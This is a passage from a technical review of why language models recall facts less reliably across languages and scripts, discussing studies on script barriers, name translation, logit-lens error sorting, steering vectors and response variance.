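Models can read familiar words in an unfamiliar script surprisingly well. In *CyrillicQA*, Thureck and Rüdian (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 790 English questions about common misconceptions, each with two possible answers. They also respelled the questions and answers by sound, once in the phonetic alphabet that linguists use and once in Cyrillic. Accuracy was 91.1 per cent in ordinary spelling, 90.5 in the phonetic alphabet and 82.9 in Cyrillic. The tokenizer split the phonetic version into the smallest fragments, barely more than one character per token, yet accuracy hardly changed. Fragmented text alone therefore does not stop a strong model from understanding a question.

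Thureck and Rüdian suggest that the Cyrillic version did worse because models keep knowledge from different scripts apart. A simpler explanation is possible, because their Cyrillic spelling merged several English sounds that the phonetic alphabet keeps separate. For example, it used т for both the t in "to" and the th in "myths". It also turned "Luke" into Лук, the Russian word for onion. (Russian normally spells Luke Skywalker's first name Люк, which also means "hatch".) They did not test a Cyrillic spelling that kept every sound distinct, which would show whether the script or the merged sounds caused the worse results.

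Serbian avoids the problem because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and text can be converted between them almost without loss. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) gave five Gemma models 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts and recorded which internal features each sentence activated. Overlap is the number of features active for both sentences divided by the number active for either. It averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Rewording a sentence within one script gave about 0.54, so changing the script altered the active features no more than changing the words did. Overlap between the scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

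A second study, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. The researchers converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters and looked at the units that respond mainly to one language. The native and Latin versions shared few of these units, with overlap usually below 0.3, and the Latin versions shared almost none with English. The separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which understood the converted text better.

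The two results differ largely because the researchers counted different things. Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues selected units tied to a particular language, which are the least likely to stay active when the script changes. A model can have separate units for recognising Latin and Devanagari text and still use the same features for meaning in both. Exposure also differs, because Serbian text is common in both scripts, but few people write Hindi the way a conversion program does.

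Both studies used whole sentences of mostly ordinary words, which give a model plenty of context for each word. A rare name has little context, and the model may never have seen it in the script of the question. Oji and colleagues created this situation by removing every Persian sentence that named a subject. For people and places with between one and ten million mentions in the English text, the model then answered 51 per cent of the Persian questions whose English versions it got right, compared with 82 per cent when it had seen the full Persian text. The full text also stated many of the facts, so the 31-point difference is a generous upper limit on the effect of the unfamiliar spelling.

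### Script as a predictor of failure

Goldman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer scores on ECLeKTic ranged from 23.5, for Portuguese facts asked about in Japanese, to 100, for German facts asked about in Indonesian, though these extremes are based on few questions. Transfer between Indonesian and the benchmark's European languages was about as good as transfer among the European languages, even though Indonesian is unrelated to them. All of these languages use the Latin alphabet.

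No other language in ECLeKTic uses Devanagari, so every transfer to or from Hindi crosses scripts. Transfers from Hindi averaged 78.6, well above the model's overall score of 65.0, while transfers into Hindi averaged only 59.6, so a difference in script alone does not explain the results. A likely reason for the gap is that Indian names often appear on the web in Latin letters, so the model was trained on both spellings, whereas a minor Portuguese or Korean name seldom appears in Devanagari. If so, the obstacle is a missing link between two spellings of a name, which may be worse in one direction than the other.

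Languages that share a script often also share ancestry, and models read some languages better than others. A study published in March 2026 tried to separate these influences. Its researchers tested five open reasoning models on ECLeKTic and on MultiLoKo, the benchmark of local knowledge: two sizes of Qwen3, GPT-OSS-120B, Olmo 3.1 32B and GLM-4.5-Air. They then fitted a linear equation to the individual answers:

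- chance of a correct answer = constant + a × script match + b × family match + c × language match + d × reading score + adjustments for the model and the source language

Each match is 1 if the question and the source agree in that respect and 0 otherwise. The reading score comes from Belebele, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, and adjusts for models understanding some languages poorly.

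The coefficient for script, a, was 0.121 on ECLeKTic and 0.133 on MultiLoKo, so a question in the source's script was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to get a correct answer than an otherwise identical question in another script. A logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes better, gave 12.4 and 13.7 points. Neither language family nor language identity had a statistically significant effect once the equation included script. The researchers concluded that the gap comes mainly from a script barrier.

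Reading ability still accounted for more of the variation in the answers than script did. A rise of one standard deviation in the reading score went with 8.8 more points on ECLeKTic, compared with 5.6 for script match.

If models stored each fact in a form tied to one language, a Spanish fact should be harder to retrieve in Italian than in Spanish, even though the two languages share an alphabet. The regression found no significant penalty for changing language within a script. But on ECLeKTic this result depends almost entirely on the seven languages written in Latin letters. For Hindi, Hebrew and Korean, a question matches the source's script only when it is in the source language, so the data cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of script. A model could share facts freely among Latin-script languages and still store Hindi facts in a Hindi-only form.

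Script match could also be a proxy for exposure. A Spanish name appears unchanged in Italian or English text, so a model has more chances to see the name, and perhaps the fact, in those languages. The coefficient also combines the effects of reading the name and writing the answer, because a question in another script usually requires an answer in that script. The model may recognise the name but fail when writing the answer.

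Faulty questions may also explain part of the coefficient. Goldman and colleagues had their translation checkers work through English for unusual language pairs. A Hindi name could therefore be respelled in English and then in Hebrew, losing information each time, while a Spanish name stays intact in Italian. If translation made the name unrecognisable in one in ten cross-script questions, and the model would otherwise have answered half of those correctly, cross-script accuracy would fall by five percentage points. MultiLoKo has its own translations and gives a similar coefficient, so the cause is unlikely to be a flaw in just one dataset, but translators have to respell rare names in both.

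### Giving the model the original name

The March 2026 study also directly tested the effect of supplying the name. The researchers wrote the opening of the model's thinking, which named the question's key entity in its source language, and let the model continue from there. For the Hebrew question, the opening would give the name in Devanagari. They also used a control opening, because any set opening can change how a model continues, whether or not it contains a useful name.

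Supplying the name in a prefix raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the question and source used different scripts, and by 0.5 points when they shared one. The larger gain across scripts is consistent with a failure to recognise names. The prefix does not contain the answer, so the model must have already stored most of the facts it recovered.

The 2.1-point gain is small compared with the script effect of 12 to 13 points. Even if it all came from better recognition, it would be about a sixth of that effect, or about an eighth after subtracting the gain within a script. The prefix also fixes questions with a badly translated name, so some of the gain may reflect benchmark errors that would stop a human reader from answering too.

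However, the experiment may miss some failures of recognition, because a reasoning model can work out the original name during its normal thinking, and then the prefix adds nothing. Goldman and colleagues found a larger effect when they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash article titles, which are often the original names, as hints. The titles raised the share of questions answered correctly in both languages by six points more than naming the source language did, whereas a general hint to use knowledge from other languages had barely any effect. But a title can also help by narrowing down the topic of a vague question.

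For well-known facts, an English name can have the same effect. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), the group that had traced facts through OLMo's training tested 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They either replaced the subject's name with its English form or added the English form in brackets after the original name. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of the largest model in each family.

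| Model | Original question | English name instead | English name added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73 | 75 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 75 | 76 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65 | 68 | 69 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43 | 54 | 56 |

The gains were largest for questions in non-Latin scripts and for OLMo, which was trained mostly on English text. But giving Gemma the English name removed only 3 of its 27 points of error. Some of the remaining errors concern facts that Gemma cannot recall in English either. Besides identifying the subject, an English name could also push the model towards the way it recalls facts in English.

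### Whether models can translate the names

If recognition fails, a model should also have trouble translating the name. Liu and colleagues tested this separately. They gave a model three examples of translated names and asked for a fourth, covering both the subjects and the answers of their facts. For each pair of languages, they compared translation accuracy with consistency, which they defined as follows:

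- consistency = facts answered correctly in both languages ÷ facts answered correctly in at least one

Across the 136 language pairs, consistency correlated with the translation of subjects at above 0.7 in every model. It correlated less strongly with the translation of answers, at above 0.5. Such correlations are to be expected even if neither skill depends on the other, because a model trained on plenty of text in two languages will tend to be good at both skills.

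The fact-by-fact results are more informative. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the answer in either direction, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10 per cent of the time. But being able to translate a name did not guarantee correct answers. Gemma 3 12B could translate at least one of the two names in over 99 per cent of cases, yet it answered correctly in both languages in only 64 per cent.

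Liu and colleagues infer that matching names across languages is necessary but not sufficient for consistent answers. The 99 per cent figure does not show that recognition almost never fails, because one correct translation out of four counted as a success. A model could pass by translating "Buddhism" without being able to identify the Buddhist. Most of the names were also well known, unlike those in ECLeKTic.

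Results are very different for harder names. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied English sentences that mention books, films, songs and places whose accepted names in other languages are often not literal translations. Qwen3-14B produced an accepted name in only 23.7 per cent of nearly 50,000 sentences, averaged over ten languages.

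They then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A translation earned 0.2 points for having the right format and a reasonable length, and one more point if it contained a name that the database Wikidata lists for that entity. After training on about 7,300 examples, accuracy on entirely different names was 31.9 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent when the model was instead trained to imitate reference translations of the same examples. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 20.2 to 29.3 per cent, while a prompt telling the model to identify the entity and consider its name raised it only to 21.9 per cent.

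The test names were new, so the model cannot have learned them from the training examples. With 128 attempts per sentence, the untrained Qwen3-8B produced an accepted name about as often as the trained model in most languages, and sometimes more often. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the names were already in the weights and that training made the model produce them on the first attempt. In 128 attempts the model could guess some names by luck, especially short ones, but luck is a poor explanation for an established film title that differs from a literal translation.

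This work concerns writing a name in another language, whereas the Hebrew question requires recognising one. A model that fails at one task may still succeed at the other, just as a person may recognise a foreign film title without being able to produce it. The results do show that the link between two names can be present in a model but unreliable.

### Training models to question the spelling

The March 2026 study tried to improve recognition itself. Gemini wrote questions about obscure or oddly spelled names, together with thinking that considers what the original name might be before answering. In one example, a Hungarian question asks when "Dzeelda" was released, and the thinking suggests this is a phonetic misspelling of the video game Zelda. The study rewrote the examples in each model's usual thinking style and used 599 to train GPT-OSS-120B and 387 to train Qwen3-30B. The answers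 did not have to be correct, because the aim was to teach the models to consider the original name, not to teach them facts.

The gap between scripts narrowed only modestly in both models. So few examples, with unchecked answers, are unlikely to have taught the models the facts in the benchmarks, so the improvement is further evidence that some of those facts were already stored. One risk of this training is that a model that learns to repair names may replace an obscure name with a more famous one. In the Hungarian example, the thinking later includes an assumption that the question is about one particular Zelda game, *Ocarina of Time*.

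None of these experiments measures how many wrong answers result from a failure to recognise the name. A more direct test would have the model write the name in the source script before answering, and score the name and the answer separately. It would also need a run without that request, since writing the name could improve the answer. If a model turns the Hebrew spelling into क्रीड़ा भारती and still answers 1985, it has identified the organisation, and the error arose later in retrieval.

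## Failures to recall the answer and failures to translate it

Once a model has identified the organisation behind the Hebrew spelling, it still has to recall the year and write it in Hebrew. Writing the year is easy because Hebrew uses the same digits as English, but writing a word or a name, such as 仏教 for Buddhism, is harder. Lu and colleagues call this late step "conversion", in which the model turns an answer held in an English-like or shared form into a word of the target language.

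A model has already retrieved the fact when it fails at conversion, but not when it fails at recall. In *Paths Not Taken*, the study behind the Thailand example, Lu and colleagues tried to count each kind of failure and then repair both from inside the model.

### Sorting the errors

Their dataset has 477 facts, each in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, which makes 2,862 items. The facts cover ten relations, such as a country's currency, an object's colour and the university a person attended. OpenAI's o1 model proposed them, and the researchers checked each one with Google Search. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model trained only to continue text, answered 21.3 per cent of the 2,385 non-English prompts correctly.

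The researchers then used the logit lens to see whether the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21 of 28, where English answers tend to peak. The table gives the number of non-English prompts in each group.

| | Correct final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| English answer ranked first at layer 21 | 385 | 407 |
| English answer not ranked first at layer 21 | 123 | 1,470 |

In 407 of the 1,877 errors (21.7 per cent), the correct English answer appeared at layer 21. Lu and colleagues attribute these errors to failed conversion and the other 1,470 (78.3 per cent) to failed recall. The two groups make up 17.1 and 61.6 per cent of all prompts, so correctly converting every English answer found at layer 21 would raise accuracy only from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent.

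The split also depends on the choice of layer. The English answer ranked first in 12 per cent of the errors at layer 20, 51 per cent at layer 26 and 43 per cent at layer 27, the last layer. The English answer therefore does appear for many of the 1,470 prompts, but only in later layers. At layer 27, the lens should show what the model is about to write, so in some of the cases counted there the model may have been about to answer in English.

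Other cases may be false matches, because the researchers counted the top-ranked token as correct if it formed any part of the English answer. A fragment such as "Sw" fits both Swedish and Swahili.

### What English prompts add to the count

A wrong answer in Japanese is a cross-lingual failure only if the model can answer the same question in English. On the half of the data reserved for testing, Llama answered only 61.3 per cent of the prompts correctly in English, its best language.

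English accuracy gives a rough upper limit on how many of the 1,470 recall errors concern facts that the model cannot produce in English either. If English accuracy is the same on the full dataset, the facts missed in English account for about 920 of the 2,385 non-English prompts. Even if all 920 were among the recall errors, the model could answer the remaining 550 or so (37 per cent) in English. The true number is probably higher, because some facts missed in English must fall into the other groups. Comparing the English and non-English results for each fact would give the exact number.

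The English results also help to estimate how many of the conversion errors are due to translation. Among English prompts with the correct answer ranked first at layer 21, the final answer was wrong 18.7 per cent of the time, although there was nothing to translate. In the other languages, the final answer was wrong in about half of the cases where the correct answer had been found at layer 21. If the causes at work in English are equally common elsewhere, they account for more than a third of what looks like failed translation.

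### Whether the model could have translated the answer

Lu and colleagues next asked the model to translate the answers directly, with prompts such as "Please translate this word into Spanish". It succeeded 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent on factual prompts. They conclude that the model does not fully use its translation ability in recall.

However, the 21.3 per cent includes every failure to recall the fact. A fairer comparison is with the conversion rate, the share of prompts answered correctly among those with the correct English answer at layer 21. This rate averaged 39.56 per cent over the five languages in the test data. The gap is then 16.5 points, which is still substantial but about half the gap in the original comparison.

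The researchers also compared neuron activations across the two tasks. In both, the MLP blocks from about layer 22 onwards had the largest effect on the answer. The cosine similarity of these blocks' activations between tasks was about 0.5, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that recall uses a different and less effective translation pathway. But the translation prompts were written in English and named the target language, while the factual prompts did neither, so some difference was inevitable. Measuring the similarity between two kinds of translation prompt would show whether 0.5 is low.

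Their more direct test used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. They averaged the state at the last position over many prompts of each kind and took the difference:

- translation vector = average state on translation prompts − average state on factual prompts

They added this vector to the layer 21 state for new factual prompts. They used the same vector for all five languages and all ten relations, so it could not contain the answer to any particular question. The conversion rate rose from 39.56 to 67.74 per cent.

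That 28-point increase is an average that gives each language equal weight. Chinese contributes nearly half of it because its conversion rate rose from zero to 67 per cent, although the model reached the correct English answer on few Chinese prompts. If each prompt counts equally, the rate rose from about 49 to 69 per cent. One of the paper's tables combines the prompt-weighted rate without the vector and the language-weighted rate with it. The rates with and without the vector also cover slightly different prompts, because the vector raised the share with the English answer at layer 21 from 29 to 34 per cent. Overall accuracy in languages other than English, which avoids these complications, rose from 20.1 to 31.5 per cent.

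Fewer than a fifth of the French and Spanish answers are spelled exactly like the English ones, and the conversion rate still rose by about 17 points when those answers were excluded, so the gain did not come mainly from shared spellings.

### Failures before the answer appears

For the larger group of errors, Lu and colleagues measured how often the relation reaches the last position. The relation word ranked first at layer 16 about 11 percentage points less often in other languages than in English, so they infer that the model often fails to identify the requested relation in non-English prompts. The rate rose to about the English level when five worked examples in the same language preceded the question.

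They therefore built a second steering vector by averaging the state at the last position of prompts with five worked examples, across all languages and relations. Adding this recall vector at double strength worked best at layer 3, long before the answer normally appears. The table shows accuracy on the test data in per cent.

| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
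| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

Lu and colleagues report an average gain of 19.04 points from using the two vectors together. In the table, the gain outside English is slightly larger, from 20.1 to 41.2 per cent, but it varies greatly between languages, with 39 points for Chinese and two for French.

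The recall vector alone raised accuracy outside English to 39.4 per cent. Adding the translation vector contributed less than two points more, compared with 11 points when it was used on its own. The two vectors therefore seem to correct many of the same errors. If they repaired separate steps, their combined gain should roughly equal or exceed the sum of their individual gains, because each newly recalled answer gives the conversion step another answer to convert. The recall vector also raised the conversion rate from 49 to 61 per cent of prompts, although the researchers had designed it to act on the earlier recall step.

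The recall vector also improved performance in English, by 11 points, so part of its effect is unrelated to crossing between languages. This gain also shows that the model had stored some of the facts it missed in English. But the gap between English and the other languages narrowed from 41 points to 33.

Lu and colleagues offer further evidence that the vector revives the English recall mechanism. Switching off the attention heads most important for English recall had little effect on non-English prompts that the model got wrong. After they added the recall vector, switching off the same heads hurt performance considerably. This fits their account, but it would fit others too. If a model gives the correct answer almost no probability, switching off the heads that support that answer cannot reduce it much further.

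### What worked examples can do

The researchers compared their vectors with three more familiar methods. In one, the model translated the question into English, answered it, and translated the answer back, in three separate prompts. The vectors did better, mainly because translation errors accumulated. For example, the model turned a Chinese question about the original language of the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* into an English question about the cathedral, and answered "Latin".

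Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) gave higher accuracy overall than the vectors, although the vectors came close in languages with non-Latin scripts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that putting five worked examples in the prompt also did better than the vectors, but they point out that users can hardly supply five examples each time they want to look up a fact.

The success of worked examples suggests a simpler explanation of the vectors' effect, which is that they may mainly push the model to give a short factual answer. This could improve both recall and conversion. A model trained only to continue text may not treat "the religion people mainly follow in Thailand is" as a request for a one-word answer. Before the intervention, the top-ranked word was often nonsense such as "WHAT", and afterwards it was often a sensible word such as "mammals".

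*PolyFact* found the same kind of failure in another model, OLMo 2 7B. In every language, the model's most common failure was an incoherent answer, such as a random number, the word "what" or a mixture of languages, even though each prompt included three worked examples. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from removing these failures. The remaining errors varied with script. In French and Spanish, the model often gave the correct answer in English, while in languages such as Japanese it more often gave a wrong answer in the correct language.

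If weak translation were the main obstacle, practice with translated text should help. *PolyFact* trained OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 on 235 million tokens of talks in several languages, with the translations side by side. When the models wrote their own answers after this training, accuracy in seven of the languages it covered fell by 7.5 points for OLMo and 8.8 for Qwen. OLMo's accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, so the training probably disrupted how it writes answers without erasing the facts. A less disruptive way of teaching translation might still help.

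Worked examples can also narrow the choice of answers. One of Lu and colleagues' English prompts lists the main religions of five countries before asking about South Korea, which leaves only a few likely answers. The recall vector averages over ten relations and cannot contain such a list. But it may lead the model to write a plausible kind of word, which for religions, colours and classes of animal has a fair chance of being correct. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would be a simple baseline for measuring this effect.

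### When a wrong answer overtakes the correct one

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) partly addressed the problem of missing facts by selecting only errors on questions the model had answered correctly in English. They built KLAR, a dataset of 2,619 facts covering 20 relations in 17 languages, and tested Llama 2 7B and BLOOM 560M, a small multilingual model. Every question ends with "The answer is:" or its equivalent in another language.

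They marked the complete answer because the first token alone can be misleading. When they asked BLOOM in Chinese which continent the Vinson Massif is on, it answered 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica). Both words begin with the same token, so checking only the first token would have counted the answer as correct.

Even when the model answered incorrectly, the correct answer on average rose in the ranking through the middle layers, both in English and in the target language. A wrong answer then overtook it in the last few layers. For example, when the researchers asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the lens showed "Ottawa" in the later middle layers, but the model answered 多伦多 (Toronto). In Spanish, it gave The Hague as the Dutch capital, although "Amsterdam" had ranked first in an earlier layer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model recalls the fact and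 then fails in the transition to the target language. They support this with averages and individual examples, so their results do not show what share of the errors follows this pattern.

Toronto is not a mistranslation of Ottawa, however. A model that had settled on Ottawa and then translated it badly would more likely produce a misspelling, an English word or nonsense. A different Canadian city suggests that two candidates were competing and that the Chinese word for Toronto received more support in the last layers, perhaps because Chinese text mentions Toronto more often. The error would then occur when the model selects an answer in Chinese, and translation would matter only because the correct candidate is weaker in that language.

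Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, also describes inconsistency between languages as partly a problem of which answer the model selects. His test included questions with more than one acceptable answer, such as the nationality of someone with two passports. On such questions, a model can answer differently in two languages without failing to recall anything. Across four models, answers differed most between languages for occupations and cities of origin, and least for capitals. He then told Gemma 3 12B, in English, to answer from the perspective of someone from another country. In eight of nine comparisons, this moved its answers towards those it gave in that country's language. Steering vectors also worked in eight of nine, but depended more on their settings.

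Competition could also arise from how a model represents languages and facts. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) measured how much the directions that represent English facts on a topic overlap with those that represent the target language. On KLAR, topics with more overlap generally had lower accuracy, most clearly in Japanese, Russian and Korean. The paper compared whole topics, so it cannot show that overlap caused any particular error.

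### Skipping the last layers

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent these errors by replacing the model's last layers with a simple formula. For each language, they fitted a matrix W and a list of numbers b to examples that the model had answered correctly:

- estimated final state = W × state at an earlier layer + b

The earlier layer was 30 of 32 in Llama 2 and 21 of 24 in BLOOM. The formula raised average accuracy from 71.47 to 76.08 per cent in Llama 2 and from 43.24 to 51.67 per cent in BLOOM. Wang and colleagues present these gains as the result of correcting failed language transition. The results for English cast doubt on that explanation, because English should need little or no such transition.

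| Model | Languages | Original (%) | With formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | English | 81.4 | 85.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Average of 11 others | 70.6 | 75.3 |
| BLOOM 560M | English | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| BLOOM 560M | Average of 6 others | 42.6 | 50.6 |

In Llama 2, the gap between English and the other languages shrank only from 10.8 to 9.8 points. In BLOOM it grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points, because English gained more than any other language. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something that also helps English, perhaps a better fit to the form of KLAR's questions. Chinese and Japanese did gain about four points more than English in Llama 2, so there may also be a smaller benefit specific to those languages. The researchers also chose the settings for accuracy and tested on the full dataset, including the examples they had used to fit the formula, so some of the gain may not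 carry over to new questions.

Lu and colleagues later also tested their two vectors on KLAR. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 languages they evaluated, by 36.5 points in Japanese and 29.5 in Chinese. A second small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, also improved in most languages but got worse in Dutch and Vietnamese. The vectors work on more than one dataset and model, though still only on models with about 3 billion parameters and on well-known facts.

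### Translating single words

Translation failures are easier to study when the model has no fact to recall. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models trained to follow instructions, Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, translate 400 common words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs). They hypothesize that much of the poor quality of model output in less common languages comes from failure to translate an answer the model has already found.

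For each word, the researchers used the lens to read the models' later layers and counted the word as solved if any layer before the last gave its correct meaning in any language except the source. They then calculated how much of the total failure was due to translation:

- translation share = (words solved at an earlier layer − words correct at the end) ÷ words wrong at the end

If a model solves 300 of the 400 words at an earlier layer but gets only 140 right at the end, translation accounts for 160 of the 260 failures, or about 62 per cent. The actual averages were 59.4 per cent for Llama and 49.6 per cent for Aya. Translation accounted for more than half of the failures in 78 per cent of the language pairs for Llama and 65 per cent for Aya. The highest share was 91 per cent, for Llama translating Spanish into Marathi.

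Aya reached the correct meaning of only about a quarter of the Telugu words at any layer, so translation accounted for just 17.5 per cent of its failures with Telugu input. A model can't translate a word it hasn't understood, just as it can't recall facts about a name it doesn't recognise.

These percentages are compatible with Lu and colleagues' much lower 21.7 per cent because the two studies count differently. Bafna and colleagues accept a correct meaning at any earlier layer and in any of 35 languages, while Lu and colleagues accept only the English word at layer 21. The looser rule gives a model many more chances to succeed. Only 48.5 per cent of the correct words that Llama produced in its middle layers were English, and only 30.7 per cent of Aya's were, so a test limited to English would miss many of them.

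The looser rule can also count words the model has not processed. "Gato" means cat in both Spanish and Portuguese, so if the middle layers merely repeat the Spanish input, the formula can count it as a correct Portuguese word. Related languages share many such words, which may help explain why the translation share was highest when the source was Spanish. Excluding every answer identical to the input would remove this problem.

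Even so, the results for languages with little training text are hard to explain unless conversion itself is difficult. When translating from Spanish and Hindi, the models found the correct meaning about as reliably for some rare target languages as for common ones, but produced far fewer correct words. But the two steps are not fully independent. When Aya translated from Spanish, it found the correct meaning 33 points less often if the target was Amharic than if it was English.

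Bafna and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter model on four language pairs. It found the correct meanings about as often as the smaller Llama but translated more of them correctly, so translation seems to improve with size. The larger model made fewer errors in total, but translation failures still accounted for a large share of them.

How much conversion matters therefore depends on the task. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) reports that failures to understand the question cause most of the gap in reasoning tasks, and that the output stage contributes little. In factual recall, conversion should matter least for dates and numbers and most for names and titles, which models often fail to translate even when nothing else is difficult. Afolabi and colleagues found that models did no better on Nigerian statistics when they could answer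 in English. This is weak evidence about names, because a statistic looks much the same in either language.

### What steering can show about stored facts

A steering vector can give good evidence that a model has stored a fact. Researchers add the same vector to every prompt, so it cannot supply the information that Thailand is mainly Buddhist and Kazakhstan mainly Muslim. If the model then names both religions correctly, and answers questions about many other facts correctly more often than it would by guessing, the information must come from its weights and the prompts.

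*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) supports this reasoning with steering vectors made from worked examples of 12 simple tasks, such as forming plurals. Across six models, steering worked best on tasks the model could already do fairly well without it (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). The vectors therefore seem to redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones.

Showing that a vector works for the intended reason is harder. Lu and colleagues compared theirs with prompts and fine-tuning, but not with random vectors or vectors from unrelated tasks. Experiments on other tasks show why such controls matter. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors of equal length in two models. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while the others had almost no effect or a negative one. In Qwen, the intended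 vector scored 0.54, and three control vectors scored higher, between 0.61 and 0.67.

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) includes a similar test with school mathematics problems in 12 languages. Accuracy averaged 65.9 per cent with the vector for the correct language, 63.6 per cent with the vector for the nearest other language, and 62.4 per cent with a random vector. Using the correct language's vector did help, but only by about 3.5 percentage points over a random one.

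An intervention can also raise accuracy by changing the task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) edited the directions in Qwen 2.5 7B that distinguish languages. The edit that helped most on mathematics raised accuracy from 62.8 to 65.8 per cent, but the share of responses in the requested language fell from 99.8 to 80.6 per cent. The share of responses that were both correct and in that language fell from 62.6 to 53.8 per cent. Lu and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they require the answer in the target language.

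Failure to steer a model towards an answer is much weaker evidence that the fact is absent. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that strong vectors near the last layers can make a model repeat itself or drift from the meaning, even when they produce the desired language. It also reports that steering towards English worked over a wider range of settings than steering away from it. A vector might therefore fail only because it is too strong or acts at the wrong layer.

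Even if the recall vector succeeded in a well-controlled experiment, the result would not show how the model stored the fact. Almost all the facts in these studies appear in many languages, so a model answering a Japanese question about Thailand may use something it learned from Japanese text. The vector could be strengthening that association without using a store that is English or shared across languages.

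Facts documented in only one language would make a better test. A researcher would select ECLeKTic questions that the model answers reliably in Hindi, build a recall vector from unrelated questions, and add it when asking the selected questions in Hebrew. Adding the same vector when asking in Hindi would measure any general improvement in recall, and adding random vectors of equal length would measure the effect of disturbing the model. If Hebrew accuracy rose clearly more than in both controls, the model would have stored facts that it can recall when asked in Hebrew but ordinarily does not. Years need little conversion between languages, so questions answered by years would nearly eliminate conversion as a cause of failure. Comparing them with questions answered by names would show how much conversion adds to the failure rate.

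## When answers are unsteady rather than absent

Steering requires access to a model's internal states, which outsiders do not have for Gemini or GPT-5, but anyone can ask a model the same Hebrew question many times and see how much the answers differ. This difference is called response variance. Piratla and colleagues argued in October 2025, and in a 2026 revision, that it causes most of the cross-lingual gap, rather than facts that the model can access in only one language.

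Kreeda Bharti was founded in 1992. If the model could retrieve that year only when asked in Hindi, Piratla and colleagues would expect its Hebrew answers to fall anywhere from 1500 BC to AD 2024. If the model is merely less confident in Hebrew, they would expect its answers to scatter around 1992. They call the first kind of error biased and the second unbiased.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the Hindi question correctly and with high confidence. In other languages its answers varied widely, but their average was close to 1992 (a reported 1991.7 ± 8.4 years at the default settings). The researchers found a similar pattern for a question sourced from English, about the protagonist of the Prizzi novels (Charlie Partanna).

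### A flatter copy or a different answer

Piratla and colleagues turn this contrast into a simple mathematical model. They treat every possible answer as one item on a list shared by all languages, so that "order of Santiago" and "ordre de Santiago" count as the same answer. Each item has a score, or logit, which softmax converts into a probability. For a given question:

- source scores = α_s × z
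- target scores = α_t × z if the error is unbiased
- target scores = α_t × z_b if the error is biased

The list z sets the order of the answers and their relative scores, and α sets how far apart the scores are. A smaller α flattens the distribution, so the same answer leads by less. The list z_b ranks a different answer first. The study aims to estimate π, the share of questions that fall into the unbiased case.

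Suppose the source scores for three possible answers are 3, 1 and 0. Halving them gives an unbiased target, and then swapping the first two gives a biased one. The table shows the resulting probabilities as percentages.

| Case | Scores | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3, 1, 0 | 84 | 11 | 4 |
| Target, unbiased | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 63 | 23 | 14 |
| Target, biased | 0.5, 1.5, 0 | 23 | 63 | 14 |

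If the first answer is correct, the unbiased target is 21 points less accurate than the source, even though both have the same most likely answer. Majority voting recovers most of that loss. If the model answers ten times and the most common answer is chosen, with ties broken at random, the first answer is chosen about 91 per cent of the time in the unbiased target and over 99 per cent in the source. Voting also raises agreement between source and target answers from 56 per cent to about 91 per cent.

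In the biased case, voting makes the model give the second answer more consistently. Agreement with the source falls from 27 per cent for single answers to under 10 per cent for voted ones. Voting can therefore serve as a diagnostic, because it should increase agreement between the two languages when they share a most common answer and reduce it when they do not.

### Why the researchers did not simply turn down the randomness

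A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At zero, the model should always take the most likely token, but this may not be a reliable substitute for asking ten times and taking the most common answer. At temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 1986 for Kreeda Bharti every time. For the year in which Lake Fucino was declared drained (1878), it gave 1870 every time, compared with an average of 1875 at the default temperature.

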